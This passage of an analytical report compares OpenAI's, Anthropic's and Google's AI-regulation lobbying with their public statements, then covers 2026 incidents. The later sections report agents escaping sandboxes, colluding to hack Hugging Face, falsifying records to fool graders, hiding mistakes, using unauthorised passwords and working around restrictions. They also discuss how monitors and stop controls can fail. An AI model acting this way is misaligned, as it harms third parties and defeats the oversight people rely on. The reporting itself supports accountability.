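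"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI did get what it asked for, but that doesn't show that its paper caused the changes. Much larger companies wanted the same thing, and some members of the Parliament thought that a high-risk label for every chatbot would cover many harmless activities. Their objection was reasonable, since most people who used GPT-3 in 2022 were not doing anything dangerous with it.

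OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views, that the law had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's aim of making AI safe. It also said it had supported the separate category for foundation models. This defence has some merit, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act is close to what Altman requested from the US Senate in 2023, except that it doesn't require a licence. The article requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce the severe risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". All three leaders had left incident reporting out of their own 2023 proposals.

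The white paper is harder to reconcile with how Altman spoke in public. In it, OpenAI described its precautions at length, called them "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that they should be enough to keep its systems off the high-risk list. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate". A Commission official who knew about the June meeting said OpenAI's staff had not explained what good regulation would look like. A year later, Altman did explain this for models that OpenAI had not yet built.

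### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate for licensing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, "but if we can't comply we will cease operating" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the law, answered that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave", DW reported.

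Altman made the remark while legislators were still deciding what the law would require, so it could have put pressure on them, though taken literally it was hardly a threat. A company that can't obey a country's law has to stop doing business there, and Google had just left the EU out when it opened its chatbot, Bard, to 180 countries. Altman also told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". This suggests that OpenAI was in touch with the people drafting the law. By October of that year, it had held seven meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament.

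### What Google wanted from the EU

Google had far more access than OpenAI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted ten meetings about AI that year between Google and European commissioners or their closest staff, compared with twelve for all civil society groups together. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and draws harsh conclusions from these figures, but its account of what Google asked for is solid because it quotes papers that Google sent to EU governments. It obtained those papers from the Swedish government.

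In September 2023 Google asked that the rules cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". It got half of this. The enacted law reserves its heaviest duties for the most capable models, but they apply whatever customers use the models for. Google also wanted to:

- remove a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which it called "unnecessary and difficult to implement"
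- limit the rules on telling people about AI to deepfakes, which would have left out ordinary chatbots
- avoid a duty to report on environmental effects

Google mostly lost these arguments. Developers must publish a summary of a model's training data and tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. They must also document a model's energy use, but not its wider environmental effects.

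None of these requests contradicts anything Hassabis said in 2023. He spoke about catastrophic risks, whereas Google's papers were largely about copyright, labelling and paperwork. The request not to regulate a highly capable model until somebody deployed it for a high-risk use comes closest to contradicting him, because a model could help a terrorist even if its developer never sold it for a sensitive purpose.

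The companies then lobbied over the code of practice, a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the law. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken it. In July 2025 Google agreed to sign, but warned that the code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025). The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories, but Meta refused to sign.

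### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models and the first of its kind in America to come close to passing. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* lists its central duties: a developer would have had to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe, and give the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. Companies that did not comply could have faced lawsuits and fines.

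The bill also required a written safety plan, a yearly outside audit from 2026, and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. It defined a catastrophe as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A developer had to decide for itself whether the risk was reasonable, and could then release the model without a licence or anyone's approval.

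OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, who signed it, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and might drive companies out of California. He wanted national rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also noted that companies could not escape the bill by moving their headquarters, because it covered any company doing business in the state. Google opposed the bill too, both directly and through trade associations.

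Anthropic took longer to decide. In July it told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. Its largest request was to remove the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic preferred to make companies liable after a catastrophe, with courts considering how good their safety plans had been. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. In August, Wiener accepted several of these changes, including dropping the agency and tightening the limits on when the attorney general could sue.

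On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying. This was lukewarm support, and it came after Anthropic had helped weaken the bill. A year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before release. Punishing a company only after a disaster is a very different approach. It is also an odd one for the kind of disaster he had described, because a company that has helped cause thousands of deaths may not be able to pay the damages.

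The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that he "buckled under industry pressure".

### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote a letter criticizing the company's opposition to an AI safety bill. They argued that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was opposing it now that a bill had been proposed (DailyAI, *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024).

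A company can ask for federal licensing and oppose a state bill without strictly contradicting itself. Altman had asked the Senate for a national agency and had not asked California to regulate AI. Different tests and deadlines in fifty states would burden a company without a proportionate gain in safety. National security agencies also know things about weapons that a state attorney general does not.

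But a preference for federal rules is a good reason to oppose a state bill only if federal rules are reasonably likely, and in August 2024 they weren't. Two senators had published an outline for licensing in 2023, and Congress had done nothing with it. SB 1047 was also much milder than the regime Altman had proposed, so it is hard to argue that the bill required too much of OpenAI. If OpenAI's only objection was that the rules should be federal, it should have supported similar duties the next time it had federal policymakers' attention.

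### From licensing to a light touch

In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI asked for preemption, complaining that states were considering 781 AI bills. Under its proposal, companies that voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models would get relief from state rules on frontier models. This was a federal framework, as Kwon had wanted, but it contained none of the compulsory duties in SB 1047. Google also asked for a national approach that would displace state laws on frontier models. Anthropic mainly recommended testing models for national security threats and limiting chip exports, and did not ask for preemption.

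On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. The chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, asked about rules like Europe's that would make companies get approval before releasing AI. Altman said that would be "disastrous". He wanted one federal framework with a "light touch", and said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. When Cruz asked whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI, Altman said he was unsure what that meant, but that a single light federal approach sounded great.

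Almost exactly two years earlier, he had asked a different Senate committee for federal licensing. A licence is a form of approval, so he had reversed his position on his most important request.

In Altman's defence, his 2023 proposal applied only above a threshold of capability, and he may have thought that no model had reached it. Cruz was asking about broad European-style rules, which Altman had never liked. The new administration also had little interest in licensing. But Altman did not tell the committee that he still favoured licences for more dangerous future models, or explain what had changed his mind. By then OpenAI's models were far more capable than in 2023, and the company anticipated in its safety policy that they might soon help people to make biological weapons.

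In its letter about SB 1047, OpenAI opposed compulsory state rules on the grounds that they should be federal. Nine months later, its chief executive opposed compulsory federal approval too in his testimony. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules in 2024, but by 2025 it evidently did not want strict ones.

### The moratorium on state laws

Later that May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal safety standard to replace them. The companies' responses to this preemption proposal are the clearest evidence of their positions that year.

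Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years and that nobody could predict what it would do in ten. He proposed that Congress instead require frontier developers to publish their safety policies and explain how they had tested their models. He was willing to let such a national standard override state laws, but he wanted Congress to write it before abolishing them.

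OpenAI's position is less well documented. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* lists it among the companies that backed the moratorium. That fits its March request and Altman's testimony, although neither asked for a moratorium with nothing in return. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the ten-year moratorium.

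Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A later attempt to put preemption into a defence bill also failed, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Amodei's article is stronger evidence than his signature on the extinction statement. He opposed a measure that would have saved Anthropic money, and annoyed an administration that buys and regulates AI. It was not a great sacrifice, though, since Anthropic already published most of what his alternative would have required.

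### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the fight over audits

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a more modest bill. It required large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, to describe their tests when they released a model, and to protect employees who reported dangers. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there was an imminent threat (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents by raising the revenue at which a company counted as large and dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

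The companies took different positions:

- Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would not wait for one.
- OpenAI did not formally oppose the bill. In August it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. It warned that California might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", as Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported. CEQA is an environmental law that many Californians blame for the state's shortage of housing.
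- Google seems to have taken no public position of its own. Trade groups to which it belongs lobbied against the bill.

OpenAI's request was partly sensible, because a company gains little by describing the same tests in three formats. But OpenAI's agreement with the federal government was voluntary, and the company could have ended it at any time. The agreement also did not require OpenAI to protect whistleblowers or tell the public about an incident. The comparison with CEQA was much too strong, because the bill mostly required companies to publish documents they were already writing.

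New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version was tougher than California's SB 53. It prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The bill had also lost an audit requirement, after months of negotiations that *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes as having "heavy industry influence".

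In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, which simplifies the history. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had not taken a position on the bill, and he criticized its definitions and fines. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the milder version that December. Google does not appear to have said much in its own name about either the RAISE Act or SB 53.

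An audit rule survived in Illinois, where SB 315 required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Trade groups argued that audits were premature because there were no agreed standards or certified auditors. Google backed three of those groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, as a member or corporate partner. The governor signed the bill in July 2026.

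OpenAI deserves credit for supporting a compulsory audit, which went further than anything it had backed in 2024 or 2025. It told Illinois legislators that it saw the bill as a step towards a single national standard for the most capable models. Such an audit is also fairly comfortable for a company, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed a policy that the developer wrote.

### Lobbying budgets and election money

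Companies that lobby Congress and the federal government must disclose their spending. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | about 3.0 | 2.22 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | about 3.1 | 3.53 |
| Google | roughly 12–15 | roughly 12–15 | roughly 12–15 | about 6.5 |

Google's annual lobbying total depends on which subsidiaries are counted, and much of it went to issues such as competition law and tax. OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their spending more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025. These figures exclude lobbying in state capitals and Brussels, where several of the most important fights over AI laws took place.

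Election spending is a clearer sign of what donors want, because it goes to groups with declared aims. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI and opposes those who want strict state laws. In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

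One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Campaign money spent this way can influence legislators far beyond one district, because anyone thinking of sponsoring a similar bill can see that they might be targeted too.

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards and was set up to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic used company money and announced the donation, so it was clearly the company's act. OpenAI can fairly say that the donations of its president, Brockman, are not its policy, because he spent his own money. But he is one of its founders and most senior executives, and he had signed the May 2023 essay that called for an international inspectorate. Neither Altman nor Hassabis made comparable donations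 to these groups.

### Amodei asks for power to block releases

In June 2026 Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential", together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. He wrote that laws about transparency had been right while the dangers were uncertain, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, had removed the uncertainty. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote. He wanted Congress to regulate frontier models in roughly the way that the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft:

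1. A qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
2. The government could block a model's release, or reverse it, if the tests showed unacceptable risks in those areas. The law would include safeguards against political favouritism.
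3. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government authorisation and inspection.
4. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

This resembles the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The main difference is that the government would have to find a reason to stop a model, while a licence requires the company to get permission. That difference may be small in practice when the tests are compulsory.

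Amodei explained his change of approach better than Altman explained his. He argued that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew how to test for them. That concern was fair, and the unclear results of Anthropic's own biological tests in 2026 suggest that it still applied. But it fits poorly with his Senate testimony of July 2023, in which he asked for compulsory testing and predicted serious biological danger within two to three years. Legislators who believed him then had good reason to start at once. By the time he returned to the idea of compulsory testing, that period was nearly over, and he admitted that governments' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

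He also wrote that the most powerful systems might one day need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." The proposal covered release and did not ask for a pause in training. In October, safety advocates complained that a leaked federal bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

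### The split over Massachusetts

A few weeks later, Massachusetts gave the companies a chance to support a measure similar to the essay's first point. On 24 July 2026 the state Senate passed a $575 million economic development package with AI rules attached (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules went further than any other state's.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the package, would require a large developer to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. The report would also have to cover models that the company used only internally, if they were materially more capable than the ones it had released. An outside auditor would check every year that the company was following the law, and independent evaluators would examine the models at least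 once every 120 days.

These evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and could publicly disagree with its conclusions. The developer could pay them, but could not make the payment depend on the result. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they would check whether the models could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The state could not use their findings to halt AI development.

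Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI and Google opposed it. The Information reported the disagreement in early September in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August, asking them to copy the Illinois audit. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, told Ryan that inconsistent rules did not make anyone safer: "It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also warned that evaluations would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks.

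Fowler may have conceded more than intended with this comparison, because an inspector who checks only a car's brake lights is not much use if a fault in its engine might kill 50 people. The warning about delays is also weak, because the amendment requires evaluations at regular intervals but does not make a company wait for one before releasing a model. Evaluations would take staff time and computing power, but OpenAI could keep selling the model in the meantime. OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent state rules is more reasonable, and it later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. It could have made that argument with more authority if it had asked for binding federal evaluations in 2025.

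Google objected that nobody had yet set standards for the tests, so developers could not know what results to expect or whether they had complied, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a short digest of The Information's report. The amendment's timetable supports this objection, because evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027 but the attorney general would have up to a year after the law took effect to publish standards for evaluators. Some companies might therefore go through two or three evaluations before the standards existed. Legislators could fix this by changing a date, though, and Google does not seem to have proposed that. Its researchers had recommended outside testing in 2023, so the company had had three years to work on standards itself.

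Cost is another problem. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an outside investigation of one security incident at OpenAI that summer used about $400,000 worth of AI. A developer with billions in revenue can easily afford that three times a year. Evaluators are often small nonprofits and may struggle to find enough qualified people, which is presumably why the amendment tells the attorney general to look for ways to fund them. California passed a less demanding law at the start of September that creates a framework for independent organisations to test models before release.

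Anthropic had more to lose from the Massachusetts bill than from SB 53, so its support for the bill was a stronger signal than its endorsement of SB 53 had been. The bill's reporting requirement would have changed little, because Anthropic had already promised in its own policy to publish risk reports every three to six months. But the bill would also have let outsiders whom Anthropic did not control examine its best unreleased models and publish their disagreements.

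In August, Anthropic employees also donated nearly $10,000 to Ron Mariano, the speaker of the Massachusetts House, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs its budget committee (NewBostonPost, *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000*, 2026). Massachusetts limits each donor to $1,000 per candidate a year, so Mariano's total required about ten donors. By late October, the employees' donations to candidates and committees in the state had passed $64,000 (Beale, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, 2026). They gave to leaders whose agreement the bill needed while those leaders were negotiating over it, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the sums are tiny compared with the money in federal races, and the employees were free to spend their own salaries.

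The House had passed its own version of the package without any AI rules, and Michlewitz was one of the six legislators appointed to reconcile the two versions. They had not agreed by early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass a joint version by 5 January 2027.

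## The 2026 security incidents and how the companies responded

Three days before the Massachusetts Senate voted to let outsiders examine unreleased models, OpenAI disclosed that one of its own had helped hack another company. By October, Anthropic and Google had also disclosed cases in which their models escaped test environments or interfered with real systems.

Altman had asked in 2023 for public standards on when to stop a training run, and Amodei had asked in June 2026 for a law requiring developers to report safety incidents promptly. Both requests are relevant to these cases, but neither was a promise about his own company.

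### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, models with software tools that keep working on a task by themselves. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see the models' full abilities.

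Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They used a shared internal service as a message board and a route to the internet, and looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers, and took passwords, private code and a limited amount of data. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

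About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway to help the others. A few refused. The agents that joined were trying to fool a check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

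### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gave a dated account of its response, including several decisions that do it no credit.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The warning did not get through to the leaders who handled the July incident |
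| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to agents moving through the internal network | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, fixed the known flaws, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Did not notice |
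| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an intruder got in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads staff to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection to the attack, and told the public a day later. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had stopped it without OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

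The worst decision came on 27 June, when staff let the test continue even though they knew that agents were using a forbidden channel and moving through the network, which a sandbox should prevent. In their defence, OpenAI describes the later attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, so the staff had no precedent to go by. But the agents took over the shared service that same week, and OpenAI restarted the hacking tests two days after discovering the takeover. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

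OpenAI's first public account left most of this out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the warnings in May and June, though it may not yet have connected them, and it did call the findings preliminary. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure for a fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report within weeks and kept that promise, publishing it on 26 August. The company deserves credit for releasing the report, which is the source of most of what outsiders can now criticize it for.

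Some experts also asked whether OpenAI had already crossed one of its own red lines. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development, covered a model that could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The agents had arguably done that in July, though there were hundreds of them and their safeguards were off. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July, which is roughly what the policy would have required, but it did not say that the policy had required this.

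### What outsiders could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data.

OpenAI initially wrote in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked, and that many of them already had an answer. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records. The falsifications were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automatic grader and not people, but they are a concern for anyone who relies on such records to supervise models.

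METR did not examine how OpenAI responded. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the internal investigation and the planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no fee, but it admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of its edits.

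Readers mostly have to trust OpenAI for the dates in the table. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper independent investigation of the most serious ones.

### Warnings from employees

On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the opening of the report. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

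OpenAI answered the specific charge only in general terms, saying that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times (2026), which carried the same article. The employees were anonymous and may have had grievances, but the emails existed, and OpenAI's own report supports their main point. OpenAI's software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim is probably a little overstated, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, but it suggests that the employees had identified the right gap.

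The article appeared while Altman was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman's personal responsibility is less clear. Employees said that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. This may clear him of ignoring the emails, but it is an awkward defence for a chief executive who had written that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential.

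AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Former employees were apparently unsurprised when OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room.

### Two pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI suspended work in its research systems in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could restart.

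On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader measure. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing the attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The announcement described the pause in the past tense and gave no dates, so outsiders could not have observed it while it was happening. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, which may have hurt the company more than the two-week pause did.

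OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during training or testing. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The safeguards still did not prevent a research model from gaining limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause covered evaluations, the kind of work in which the July attack had begun. A spokesperson told Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards and improvements to the models' behaviour. Altman admitted that the company's review of earlier incidents had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

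Both pauses count in OpenAI's favour because the company stopped valuable work without a law requiring it to, and the second time it stopped for a much smaller breach. But OpenAI chose when each pause would end, and the second lasted less than two weeks. When it restarted, outsiders had only the company's word that it had fixed the problem. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published three weeks later, explained that the company had built offline environments for training and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

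### A faster way to stop

On 18 November OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically, and when somebody orders a halt to a research job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

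A faster switch would have made little difference in the summer, although the 35 seconds attracted attention. The staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but chose not to. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order to stop, and that order came nearly eight weeks after the message board was first seen.

A less striking rule from August does more to address this. After the most severe alarms, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI was also working on systems that would end a test if nobody answered the alarm.

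The rule works only as well as the alarms, and many of them depend on what models write while they reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in August that this written reasoning does not always reveal a model's motives, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitors also examine the models' actions and internal activity, which should help. But these controls have not yet had a public test as severe as the one in July.

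### The incidents OpenAI had not reported

A day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it described another incident, in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted on the programming site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 16 September, it disclosed six more (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In these, models concealed mistakes, invented data, looked for passwords they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites without asking. One model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers. The earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

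That day OpenAI also set deadlines for publishing incidents. It will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially ones involving other organisations, can take longer. Any employee can now report a suspected incident, and can appeal to senior leaders if someone overrules them. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard for disclosure.

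Within days, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack others, including American government sites. Mills reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and most of the incidents caused no known harm. Yet on 28 July OpenAI had written of "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's exposed passwords. Its review was evidently at an early stage then, and anyone relying on that statement would have greatly underestimated the problem.

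### Anthropic's disclosures

By mid-August, Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised access by Claude, which Forkast counted among three major evaluation breaches in three weeks. Anthropic said its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but on 2 September *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had since halted some of its training.

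Anthropic was open about how often its models misbehaved in tests. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported that the model had tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test in which escaping was the only way to finish the task. It also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. Publishing such rates helps people judge a model before they use it, but does not inform anyone whose website the model has already interfered with.

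On 9 October Anthropic published a report on actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's reputation suffered most from a small incident. In July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little time. The police were angry about Anthropic's response and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Their criticism was reasonable. Anthropic could not report what it had not detected, but a company that lets a model use the live internet should be able to detect within days that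 it has contacted the police.

The delay looks worse because Amodei had asked Congress in June, weeks before the tip, for a law requiring prompt incident reports. That does not make him insincere, since such a law would probably have covered more serious events and a company can support a rule that would embarrass it. But Anthropic did not need a law to check what its own models were doing online or to tell the people affected.

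In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed misconfiguration, an explanation it later walked back. The cause matters to anyone writing rules because engineers can correct a badly configured test environment, but if a model looks for ways around barriers, correct settings will hold only until it finds a gap that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

### Google's disclosures

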